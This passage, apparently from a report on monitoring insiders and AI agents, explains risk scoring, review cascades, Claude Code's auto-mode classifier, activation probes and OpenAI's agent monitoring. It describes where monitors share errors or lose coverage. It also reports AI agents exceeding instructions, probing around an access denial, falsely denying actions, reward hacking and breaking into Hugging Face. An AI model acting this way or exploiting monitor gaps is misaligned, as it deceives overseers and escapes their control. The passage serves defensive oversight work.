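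The best alarm setting changes as misconduct becomes more common. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) works through an example in which a language model drafts replies to customers, with an assumed cost of $50 for a missed error and $0.42 for an unnecessary check. When 2% of drafts contained errors, the cheapest option was one monitor with a strict threshold. At 20%, it was cheaper to flag a draft whenever either of two monitors objected.

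### Combining weak signals into a risk score

Risk scores combine signals that are too weak to justify a review on their own. In IBM's example, several failed logins in a short time produce a low-scoring alert, while the use of several USB drives together with abnormal downloads produces a higher-scoring one. The security team keeps the low-scoring alerts because together they may point to a slow-moving threat. However, the threshold rule requires a probability, and a total of 70 points is not one.

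Points scored in *log-odds* (the natural logarithm of the odds) can be converted into a probability. Each signal multiplies the odds of guilt by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more common the signal is among guilty people than innocent ones. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. In this invented example, an employee starts at the firm's base rate.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Points added | Running total | Probability of guilt |
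|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | – | – | −6.91 | 0.1% |
| Logins at unusual hours | 4 | 1.39 | −5.52 | 0.4% |
| Recent resignation | 5 | 1.61 | −3.91 | 2.0% |
| Bulk download from the file server | 10 | 2.30 | −1.61 | 16.7% |

None of the three signals alone would raise the probability of misconduct above 1%. Together they easily justify reading the employee's logs, but they do not raise the probability to the 35% threshold for an interview.

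Adding points in this way assumes that the signals are independent among guilty people and among innocent people. Suppose the firewall also reports a large transfer, which has a likelihood ratio of 10 by itself. Adding another 2.30 points would raise the probability to 67%, and the firm would interview the employee. But if every bulk download causes a large transfer, the firewall has only recorded the same event again, and the probability is still 16.7%. If the two signals overlap only partly, the correct ratio is the share of guilty bulk downloaders who also make a large transfer, divided by the share of innocent bulk downloaders who do. If those shares are 90% and 60%, the ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 23%.

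Monitors that read the same material can also overlap in this way. Raghav paired the activation probe with a text monitor that read the same conversation, and stopped the agent only if both raised an alarm. When false alarms were limited to one in twenty harmless sessions, the best pair caught 9 of 38 leaking sessions, while the probe alone caught 10.

Elkan notes that methods that assume independence tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, but often rank cases in the right order. Double counting is therefore less damaging if the team only wants to know whom to review first. The team can get usable probabilities by counting only the strongest signal in each related group, or by fitting the weights of all the signals together on past cases. It should then check those probabilities against review outcomes. If reviewers examined 200 cases scored at 10%, about 20 should have proved harmful.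 A firm with two offenders a month will need years to collect enough cases for this check, so its probabilities will remain rough.

A score may also reflect the wrong base rate. Developers often train detectors on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If such a detector gives a case a 90% probability of harm, the odds are 9 to 1 when half of all cases are harmful. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the odds are 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%. The payroll clerk's case would then fall just below the threshold for a review.

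### Thresholds set by capacity

In practice, as Pramod and colleagues observe, the number of cases that reviewers can handle usually determines the threshold. A team that can examine ten people a month reviews the ten with the highest scores. This keeps the workload steady, but the threshold no longer depends on what a review costs or the harm it prevents. A threshold set by capacity differs most from one set by costs and benefits when misconduct increases. The following table reuses the bell-curve example and applies the clerk's 1% threshold to everybody.

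| | 2 guilty employees | 20 guilty employees |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold set by risk | 16 people reviewed, recall 88% | 90 people reviewed, recall 96% |
| Threshold set by capacity | 10 people reviewed, recall 83% | 10 people reviewed, recall 49% |

In an ordinary month the two methods give similar results, and reviewing the extra six people would barely pay for itself. If the number of offenders rises to 20, the capacity limit leaves 80 worthwhile cases unexamined. Reviewing them would cost $8,000 and prevent losses of about $95,000. The firm would need to notice the change and then borrow reviewers quickly. An unusually high share of guilty people among the ten reviewed would be a good clue that offending had risen. The risk-based threshold also depends on noticing the change, because the team has to update the base rate before calculating the new probabilities.

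When there is little misconduct, a capacity limit has the opposite fault, because the team still reviews ten people even if none of them has a probability of misconduct above 1%. Some of those reviews may be useful as random checks, but the firm should not treat a place in the top ten as evidence against anyone.

If the team cannot review every case, it should rank cases by the expected loss a review would avert, not by probability alone. For example, a database administrator with a 0.5% probability of misconduct might represent an expected loss of $2,500, and a payroll clerk with an 8% probability might represent $800. The team should review the administrator first unless that review would take more than about three times as long as the clerk's.

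Ranking cases also requires scores that differ at the top. One monitor that Pramod and colleagues built gave its maximum score to about a quarter of harmless sessions, so no threshold could bring its false positive rate below about 25% without switching off the alarms. A team with time to review only 1% of cases would have had to choose among the tied sessions at random or find another signal to separate them.

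## Automated review in tiers

A security team with time for ten reviews a month can still have everything checked if software does most of the checking. The usual arrangement is a *cascade*, in which each tier examines only what the previous tier flagged. Cascades have a long history in machine learning, as Kramár and colleagues note. In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones used one to find faces in photographs, with quick tests that discarded most of the picture before any slower test ran.

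### Cost and recall in a cascade

With three tiers, the expected cost of a case is

cost = c₁ + f₁c₂ + f₁f₂c₃

Here c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the costs of examining one case at each tier. The first tier escalates a share f₁ of all cases, and the second escalates a share f₂ of the cases it receives. Suppose the example firm has a quick automated check that costs $0.001 per action and escalates 10% of actions, a slower one that costs $0.01 and escalates 5% of the actions it receives, and human review that costs $10 per action. The average cost is 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 10, or $0.052 per action, which is $5,200 a day. Human review accounts for $5,000 of that, although people examine only 500 of the 100,000 actions. Halving f₂ would save $2,500 a day, while making the first check free would save $100.

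The recall of the whole cascade is a product:

overall recall = r₁ × r₂ × r₃

r₂ is the second tier's recall among the harmful cases that the first tier escalated, and r₃ is the third tier's recall among those that the second escalated. With values of 95%, 90% and 90%, the cascade catches 77% of harmful actions. The overall false positive rate is a product of the same kind. A team that tests each tier separately on all harmful cases and multiplies the results will usually get too low a figure for recall, because the cases that pass the first tier tend to be the more obvious ones.

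The first tier should favour recall because later tiers can correct its false alarms, but nobody corrects its misses unless the firm also samples unflagged cases at random. Suppose the firm lowers the first tier's threshold so that it escalates 20% of actions instead of 10%, and its recall rises from 95% to 99%. If the second tier clears nearly all the extra harmless actions, the change costs about $100 a day and catches one more harmful action every three days. Raising the final human reviewer's recall by the same proportion would probably cost far more.

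### When tiers make the same mistakes

A later tier in a cascade mostly removes false alarms, so it adds little if it flags the same harmless actions as the tier before it. Suppose two tiers each flag 10% of harmless actions. If their errors are independent, both tiers flag about 1,000 harmless actions a day at the example firm. If the second tier also flags half of the first tier's false alarms, that number rises to 5,000. This could happen if both tiers react to the subject of the work, such as any mention of passwords.

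Firms also run two monitors side by side and act if either raises an alarm. The second monitor's purpose is then to catch what the first one misses. Two monitors that each miss 20% of harmful cases will together miss 4% if their errors are independent. But if neither can detect 15% of harmful cases, and only their remaining misses are independent, the pair will miss just over 15%, so the firm pays for two monitors to reduce its misses by about a quarter.

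Review tiers that run on the same model may share errors. *AI safety at the frontier*, a digest of research papers, reports that AI monitors were up to five times more likely to approve an action when it appeared in the conversation as their own previous turn. The effect came from implicit cues, not from a statement about who had written the action. A firm whose reviewer and agent run on the same model should therefore at least give the reviewer the session as a document to judge, rather than have it continue the agent's conversation. Using a different model or another kind of evidence is a stronger precaution.

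### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Auto mode replaces permission requests in Claude Code with an automated check. Most actions never reach its classifier. Anthropic exempts a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as tools for reading files, searching text and planning. It also exempts edits to files inside the user's project, which the user can review later through version control. Users can add rules that exempt more tools, but auto mode suspends any rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code, because the most damaging commands would otherwise bypass the check.

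The classifier handles everything else, including system commands, web requests, outside tools, new sub-agents and file operations outside the project. In the version Anthropic described, it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and has two stages. In the first, the model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Actions it allows go ahead. If it blocks an action, the same model receives the same material with an instruction to reason carefully, and its second answer determines whether the action is blocked.

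At both stages, the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes what the agent wrote about its actions, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve them. It also removes the results of tool calls, because those may contain hostile instructions from a web page or file. Adding both back made the classifier worse on Anthropic's test of agents that exceed their instructions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read. Removing the user's messages as well gave the lowest miss rate, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. A drawback of the chosen version is that if the agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

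The classifier's instructions combine a fixed text with three parts that a firm can change. The first lists what to trust, which by default is only the code repository in use. The second has more than twenty rules that block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, switching off logs or interfering with other people's jobs. The third lists exceptions, such as installing software that the project already declares. The classifier applies the blocking rules first, then the exceptions, and then considers what the user authorised. It must judge an action by its real effect, so if the agent writes a program and runs it, the classifier examines the program.

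Under the authorisation rules, anything the agent decides on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user had asked for a cancellation, but perhaps not of that job, which could have belonged to a colleague.

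Agents that delegate work need extra checks. A sub-agent receives its task from another agent, in a message that looks to the classifier like one from the user. The classifier therefore examines the task at the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's words. At the example firm, this check could have caught planner-02 passing on a wider permission than Dana Ortiz had given. When the sub-agent finishes, the classifier reviews the sub-agent's whole history in case something it read hijacked it. The first check can refuse the handover, but the second only attaches a warning to the results.

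A separate probe scans the results of tool calls before the agent reads them. If a web page seems to contain planted instructions, the probe adds a warning but does not withhold the page. The probe and the classifier examine different material, so one may catch an attack that the other misses.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. Repeated blocks bring in the user, or end the run if no user is present. The agent needs to be able to continue after a block because false alarms add up over a session. If a session has 100 actions and errors are independent, a false positive rate of 0.4% would produce at least one mistaken block in a third of sessions. Few people would keep the check switched on if each mistaken block ended the session.

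### Results at each stage

Anthropic measured the classifier's errors after each stage, on the 10,000 real actions and 52 real cases mentioned earlier and on 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real cases missed | Invented cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter followed by reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

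The reasoning stage removed about 95% of the filter's false alarms, even though it used the same model and nearly the same instructions. So a second tier can correct the first tier's false alarms without running on a different model. But the reasoning stage could not improve recall, because it reviewed only actions the filter had flagged for blocking. It released about 11% of the dangerous ones.

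The 95% confidence interval for the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The true rate could fall outside that range for two reasons. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they leave out actions nobody noticed. It also tuned the filter on the same cases, which probably makes the 6.6% look better than it should. The 1,000 invented cases give a more precise estimate, but only for one kind of harm and only for attempts that Anthropic generated.

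At the example firm, 10 of 100,000 daily actions are harmful. If every action goes to the classifier, the rates give the following results.

| | Actions still under suspicion | Harmful among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 100,000 | 10 | 0.01% |
| After the filter | About 8,500 | 9 | 0.1% |
| After reasoning | About 408 | 8 | 2% |

An action flagged by the two stages together is about 200 times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but 400 of the 408 flags are false. That many false flags is tolerable when the agent only has to try again. It would be harder to justify if each flag started an inquiry into the employee who launched the agent.

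### Whether each stage pays for itself

The filter saves money compared with reasoning about every action, but how much depends on the relative prices of the two stages. If a reasoned judgement costs k times as much as a one-token answer, the two stages together cost 1/k + 0.085 of what reasoning about everything would cost. For example, if k is 10 and a one-token answer costs $0.001, reasoning about all 100,000 actions would cost $1,000 a day, while the two stages would cost $185, with $100 for the filter and $85 for the reasoning. If k were only 3, the two stages would cost 42% as much as reasoning about everything.

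A low ratio is plausible in long sessions, because the model has to process the whole record before it can give even a one-token answer, and this may take more compute than writing out the reasoning. Anthropic keeps the input to both stages identical except for the final instruction, so the second stage can reuse almost all of the first stage's processing. This reduces the compute needed for the second stage but not for the first, which runs on every action outside the exempt list.

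The $815 the filter saves each day is small beside the possible harm. The filter misses about two harmful actions every three days. If one harmful command costs the firm $50,000, the figure used earlier for the live production system, reasoning about every action would pay for itself by catching one more such command every two months. Speed is the better argument for the filter. If a reasoned judgement took five seconds, reasoning about every action would add more than eight minutes to a session of 100 actions. Reasoning only about the actions the filter flags would add about 43 seconds.

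The reasoning stage is easier to justify on cost if a person would otherwise have to examine the flags. At $10 per flag, reviewing all 8,500 would cost about $85,000 a day, while reviewing the 408 left after the reasoning stage would cost $4,080. With the reasoning stage, the firm would miss about one more harmful action a day. Even if people recognised every harmful action they saw, the stage would be worth having unless a missed action cost more than about $78,000. Anthropic's trial with human testers gives no reason to expect people to be that accurate. Some systems are valuable enough for a missed action to cost that much, and Anthropic advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

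### Activation probes as a first tier

Having a model reread every session can be expensive. The January issue of *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) notes that a monitor as capable as the model it watches may double the cost of running that model. Activation probes add almost no cost because they use activations the watched model has already computed (*GateWatch*, 2026). They are less accurate on their own, so developers often pair a probe with a language model as the second stage, according to *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026).

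Kramár and colleagues tested this combination on requests to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, looking for people who wanted help with cyberattacks. Their cascade treats a request as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and as harmful if it is above an upper one. It sends the requests in between to a language model. In auto mode, by contrast, the second stage examines everything the first one flags.

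The table shows how some of the classifiers performed on their own. The weighted error combines the error rates on all their test sets, with most weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

| Classifier | Ordinary long requests flagged | Attacks within long requests missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages over the whole request | 0.5% | 99% | 48% | 6.2% |
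| Probe that looks for the worst short passage | 1.2% | 3% | 42% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 6% | 21% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 13% | 34% | 2.2% |

The long requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, most of them ordinary code. A harmful passage of 900 tokens makes up a thousandth of such a request and barely changes its average. The better probe takes weighted averages over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest. However, more stretches mean more chances of a false alarm, and one design that kept only the highest scores flagged 82% of ordinary long requests. Agents' sessions can be just as long, so a firm should test its probes on whole sessions instead of short extracts. Training on long inputs also works, but it cost the team 22 times as much as training on short ones.

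The cascade of the better probe and Flash had its lowest error, lower than either achieved alone, when it sent about 8% of requests to Flash. At another setting, the cascade still did better than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. A cascade can miss fewer attacks than its language model would alone because the probe flags outright some requests that the model would have let through. The confidence intervals mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but the saving is too large to be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more expensive model, did no better than Flash as a second stage.

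The disguised attacks limit the saving. The better probe missed 42% of them at its chosen threshold, twice as many as Flash did. Flash never receives the ones that score below the lower threshold, so a firm that expects determined adversaries would have to set that threshold low and pay for Flash to review more requests.

The research informed Google DeepMind's deployment of probes in the public versions of Gemini, and *AI safety at the frontier* discusses Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ as another example of the same combination. Both are designed to detect users who want to misuse a model, not agents that exceed their instructions. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), by the AI research company Goodfire, is closer to agents' own conduct. Goodfire found an internal signal that accompanies *reward hacking*, in which a model cheats to get a good score on a task, and built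 probes that detect it as it happens.

*Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for running probes on live traffic, either as part of the model's own processing or alongside it. Probes that run as part of the processing can stop the model before its next token but may slow it down. Probes that run alongside don't slow the model, but when they fall behind, the software by default discards data instead of making the model wait. This is sensible for a commercial service, but it means coverage can drop below 100% when the system is busiest, so the firm should track how much data the software discards and raise an alarm if the amount climbs.

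Some newer probes give the next tier more than a score. The probe in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* scores each token and raises an alarm at the first one to pass the threshold, which at least shows the next tier where to start reading. *GateWatch* uses short logical rules that people can read, though the paper's best ordinary probe was more accurate. The system is meant for firms that need many monitors at once, and its developers tested it with 1,000 monitors running alongside one model.

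### OpenAI's March design

OpenAI began with almost no automated cascade. In March 2026 a strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviewed nearly all sessions of OpenAI's internal coding agents and sent suspicious ones to people. The company also ran other monitors, including older models, on the same sessions. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking received the entire conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The model assigned each suspicious case a category and a severity within 30 minutes of the session's end.

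This is nearly the opposite of Anthropic's approach, which withholds the agent's reasoning from the classifier. When an agent's steps look harmless but its reasoning reveals a bad purpose, only a monitor that reads the reasoning can detect the problem. However, a monitor that sees only the agent's commands cannot be misled by an innocent account of a destructive one. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary, and a firm that runs both has monitors that are less likely to make the same mistakes.

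The roughly 1,000 moderate alerts in five months come to about seven a day, few enough for people to examine each one properly. If the system reviewed 20 million sessions in that time, about one in 20,000 raised such an alert. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare and serious misconduct such as coherent scheming. The absence of such alerts is reassuring only to the extent that the monitor would have recognised the misconduct, and the company says it cannot yet measure the miss rate on real work with confidence. If the monitor has a 50% chance of catching each case, and the cases are independent, there is a 6% chance that it would miss all of four cases. If it has a 10% chance of catching each one, there is a 5% chance that it would miss all of 28. The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported separately, as well as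 others, but the incidents employees notice are probably among the easier ones to detect.

The review also helped OpenAI correct a cause of misconduct. After a message denied it access, one agent tried several ways around the restriction before settling on a permitted method. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged these attempts. It rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

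Less than 0.1% of the traffic went unreviewed, mostly in custom or local setups. That could still be up to 20,000 out of 20 million sessions, or twenty times the number of moderate alerts. The unreviewed setups may also be riskier than average, since people build custom setups for unusual work.

### The gaps that appeared in July

A review that begins after a session ends is a poor fit for an agent that works for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways that the company's earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and restored limited use after making several changes, including monitoring the whole course of a session.

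The same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a cybersecurity evaluation. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes the company's judgement that its current monitor of written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight and had an interest in defending the monitor, so the estimate may be generous. The monitor was not running on those agents, and even the most accurate reviewer cannot detect activity that it never receives. The March figure of 99.9% was for standard coding work inside the company, which may be why it did not reveal this gap.

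### OpenAI's October design

By late October 2026, OpenAI had four automated layers of review ahead of its human responders, numbered 0 to 3: activation probes, a reviewer model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. OpenAI says they are meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. The March system reported on a session only after it had finished, up to half an hour later.

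The new layers at either end address different weaknesses. Probes add evidence that does not depend on what the agent writes. *AI 185 preference cascade*, a commentary from September 2026, argued that OpenAI was extremely dependent on reading its models' reasoning, and that its newer Astra model was substantially harder to monitor this way than its Sol model. If reasoning text becomes less informative, every tier that relies on it gets worse at the same time. Henry makes a related complaint about the Hugging Face break-in. As far as the public reports show, nobody examined the internal activations of the model involved, and the investigators had to rely mainly on what the agents had written.

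It is less certain that probes can fill that gap in long agent sessions. Henry himself cites Google DeepMind researchers who wrote in December 2025 that most existing methods for studying a model's internals worked poorly with large models, complex environments and long chains of reasoning. OpenAI checks its system against recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which is the right kind of test for whether probes work in these sessions.

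A firm that copies the four layers has to decide whether the probes select the sessions that the reviewer model reads or run alongside it. If the reviewer costs $0.50 a session, reading all 1,000 of the example firm's daily sessions costs $500, and reading only the 5% that a probe selects costs $25. But if the probe catches 85% of harmful sessions, the whole system can catch at most 85%. Running the probe alongside the reviewer saves no money, but it gives the firm earlier warnings and may catch some sessions that the reviewer would have passed. At $500 a day, running both on every session seems better value. A company with tens of millions of sessions might reasonably let the probe select what the reviewer reads, at least for its less sensitive work.

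The later layers deal with cases that a single reading cannot settle. A reviewer model judges the record it receives, while an investigating agent can look for more evidence, such as other sessions that used the same credentials. Such an investigation takes much more computing. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent roughly $400,000 on analysing the Hugging Face break-in with the help of AI agents. The evidence included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from the agents' message board.

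That comes to about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board. At the same price, investigating every session at the example firm would cost $300,000 a day, while investigating one in a thousand would cost $300 a day. METR was also constrained by its limit on tokens per minute, which it had to ask OpenAI to raise from 40 million to 180 million and then to 400 million. A firm that expects to investigate a large incident quickly should therefore arrange the capacity beforehand.

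METR also ended its investigation unsure whether its AI assistants had reported accurately on the agents they were studying. An investigating agent can misread a transcript or leave out something important, and these errors are hard to spot from its summary alone. Its report should therefore cite the exact log entries that support each finding, so that the person who receives the case can check them without reading millions of tokens.

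## Human review and investigation

Automated tiers can narrow a day's activity to a few suspicious cases, but a person still has to establish what happened and decide how to respond. For example, the invented employee's odd login hours, resignation and bulk download put his probability of misconduct at 16.7%. That justifies reading his logs but not a formal interview, which requires 35%.

### From alarm to decision

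The reviewer starts by checking the record. A backup program may have copied the files under the employee's account, or an agent may have used his password. Two tools may also have reported the same download, in which case it counts once.

The next step is to look for an innocent explanation, because an alarm can accurately detect a harmless event. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that handle an organisation's security alarms, and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of many false positives, but attributed most of them to "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detects an event that has a legitimate reason.

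A check is useful if its result would differ between an innocent employee and a guilty one. Suppose the manager wrote a handover list before the alarm, and all the downloaded files are on it. If such a match is ten times as common among innocent employees as among guilty ones, the probability of misconduct falls from 16.7% to 2%. Suppose instead that the files belong to another team and went to a personal account. If that combination is 20 times as common among guilty employees, the probability rises to 80%, and an interview is justified.

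The explanation for an alarm should come from a source the employee does not control. When Google first interviewed Linwei Ding, it obtained only his own assurances, although logs of his earlier uploads already existed. A reviewer who confirms one improper upload should search the employee's history without waiting for a second alarm.

Wider inquiries take people and time. Yang, Iyer and Wang studied the security centre of a US supercomputing facility, including reports on 227 successful attacks over 20 years. In Yang (2024), a presentation of the work, 107 reports recorded which analysts took part, and about two-thirds of those involved more than one analyst. Analysis after an attack took 53.2 days on average. Most flagged cases are much simpler, but a team staffed only for those will have nobody free for a serious one.

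After investigating, the reviewer can close the case, watch the person or agent for a fixed period, restrict access, or refer the matter to someone with more authority. The reviewer also sends a label back to the earlier tiers, which needs more detail than "true alarm" or "false alarm".

| Finding | What the team should do with it |
|---|---|
| The record was wrong | Repair the log and leave the case out of the training data |
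| The event was real but legitimate | Label it harmless and record the reason, such as an approved migration |
| Someone broke a rule by mistake | Label it separately and correct the permission or instruction that led to it |
| Misconduct | Label it harmful and remove the affected days from the person's baseline |
| The reviewer could not tell | Label it unknown |

The last row is easy to get wrong. If a busy team closes unresolved cases as harmless and then trains its detector on those labels, the detector will learn to ignore the cases that were hardest to investigate.

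### How the path differs for employees and agents

| | Employee | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Limit access to the material at risk | Pause the session and revoke its credentials |
| Evidence to preserve | Logs, and any messages and devices the firm may lawfully examine | Instructions, tool calls and results, working files, settings and model version |
| Source of an explanation | The employee, colleagues and documents | The user who started it, the stored record and a rerun of the task |
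| Who decides | A manager, with advice from human resources and lawyers, after a hearing | The agent's owner and the security team |
| Possible outcomes | No action, training, reduced access, dismissal, referral to the police | Restored access, narrower permissions, new instructions, withdrawal of the model |

A firm can pause an agent on much weaker evidence than it needs to suspend a person. A pause that wastes $20 of work and could prevent a $50,000 loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss exceeds 0.04%. Suspension can damage an innocent employee's reputation even if the firm later apologises. Human resources and legal staff therefore join the case before an interview, and somebody other than the investigator should hear the employee's answer. Until then, as few people as possible should know about the case, since most flagged employees have done nothing wrong.

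Commands that an agent has already queued may run after it stops, so the team should revoke the agent's credentials at the same time as pausing its session. The team should copy the working files before closing the session, because a temporary machine may delete them. Any sub-agents may have their own credentials. When the 3,100 customer records were deleted, stopping cleanup-07 would have left planner-02 able to give the same excessive permission to another agent.

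The team can ask the agent why it acted, but should treat the answer only as a lead, since one of OpenAI's agents falsely denied what it had done. Rerunning the saved task is more informative, although a harmless rerun proves little if the agent's behaviour varies between runs. An investigator who finds that an employee stole files widens the inquiry to that person's history and contacts, whereas one who finds that an agent misread an instruction looks for other sessions with the same model and instructions.

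### Continuous vetting in the US government

The US government runs a very large tiered monitoring system for people. It used to reinvestigate employees and contractors with security clearances every five to ten years. *Continuous vetting* replaces most of those reviews with automated checks. At the end of June 2026, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which conducts most federal background investigations, retired its scheduled reinvestigations with a few exceptions. Cleared contractors must still update a questionnaire every five years, according to Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*.

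In the process that DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes, automated checks search criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records. When they produce an alert, the agency assesses whether it is valid and worth investigating. Investigators then gather facts, and adjudicators decide whether to uphold, suspend or revoke the person's clearance. Some agencies do part of this work themselves. The U.S. Coast Guard's own security centre assesses alerts and determines whether the person can supply information that would settle the concern. The Energy Department orders a full reinvestigation only if it cannot resolve an alert or something the person reported, according to the *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026) from ISOO, the office that oversees classified information.

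The main advantage of continuous vetting is speed. Inside Defense's *All DOD clearance holders enrolled in continuous vetting program* describes a 2021 alert about a clearance holder wanted for attempted murder over an incident the day before. The alert led to an arrest five and a half years before the person's next scheduled review. DCSA chose this example to promote the programme, so it does not show how often alerts uncover anything serious.

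In April to June 2026, the latest period with official figures, 78% of the vetted federal workforce was enrolled, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which is responsible for the reform. In *Personnel Vetting*, Czyz (2026) told Congress on behalf of the Government Accountability Office that alerts needing review had grown from about 30,000 a quarter in the 2023 fiscal year to more than 100,000 in the spring of 2025. Jones estimates, from measuring the bars in an official chart without printed values, that the number later peaked near 125,000 and fell to about 50,000 a quarter by early 2026.

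Investigation has become a bottleneck. The number of alert cases waiting for investigators grew from 9,000 to 27,000 during the quarter covered by the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). On average, about 200 more cases arrived each day than investigators finished. According to ClearanceJobs, contractors complained at a committee meeting in September that an open alert can stop an employee from moving to a new programme and that DCSA gives no estimate of when it will be resolved. Some of the delay occurs because people who have changed employers are hard to reach. The contractors asked DCSA to involve company security officers earlier, because these officers usually have current contact details.

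Reviewers need to sort a long queue of alerts by risk. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that 92% of alerts at the Department of Homeland Security were low risk, 6% medium and 2% high, and that reviews took 13 days on average. If reviewers took such alerts in order of arrival, each high-risk case would wait behind dozens of minor ones.

Neither of the council's documents gives the share of alerts that end in suspension or revocation, so outsiders cannot calculate the system's precision. The council rates progress on risk management as "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting. The checks search outside records, which could reveal a debt or an arrest, but they do not monitor behaviour at work, so they would not have detected Ding's uploads.

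### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Reviewers in continuous vetting have days or weeks for a case, while a person who approves an agent's actions one by one may take a few seconds for each. Anthropic tested how well this quicker review works by planting dangerous commands in approval requests. A research vendor recruited the 1,053 testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. The software changed only the text of the request, so approving it did not run the dangerous command.

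The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, so readers can calculate how often both caught a command and how often both missed it.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
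| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed (top row). If testers and classifier had made independent mistakes, testers would have refused about 16, so both seem to have struggled with some of the same commands. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, only six more than the classifier alone.

The difference between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance, but the experiment favours the classifier in several ways. Anthropic sells the classifier, and the testers, with no code of their own at risk, may have approved everything to finish paid work quickly. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while the real cases, of which the classifier missed 17%, often depended on what the user had authorised. The experiment measured only recall on dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything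 would have scored 100%, but the classifier's 0.4% false positive rate on real work shows that it does not block everything.

The classifier's rate stayed flat over a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to 5%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation for the fall, but part of it may be that testers who got through 50 requests were hastier from the start.

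Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as the deletion of rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. Auto mode did better at every level of severity.

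This evidence comes from real work, where users had something to lose, so it addresses one objection to the experiment. But the percentages describe only flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 300 auto mode sessions per 10,000 of each. Serious harm would then occur in about 6 manual sessions and 7 auto mode sessions per 10,000, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic did not publish the flagging rates. People who choose auto mode may also do different work from people who approve each action.

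The two studies are good evidence against relying on a stream of approval requests, but they provide much less evidence about an investigator who has an hour to read one suspicious case and is responsible for the answer. They also show why a firm should not treat routine approvals as training labels. If Anthropic had trained a classifier on the testers' answers, the training data would have labelled 910 of the 1,053 dangerous commands as safe.

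### Why people miss rare cases

Psychologists found a similar problem in visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Later experiments by the same group traced most of the effect to a shift in judgement, in which people who rarely find anything become more likely to answer that nothing is there, although they can still tell images with a target from those without.

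Reviewers at the example firm would work in the same range, because 8 of the 408 actions still flagged each day after both stages of the classifier are harmful, or 2%. Reading a log differs from searching a picture, so the 30% is not a forecast for these reviewers, but there is no obvious reason why they would not show the same shift.

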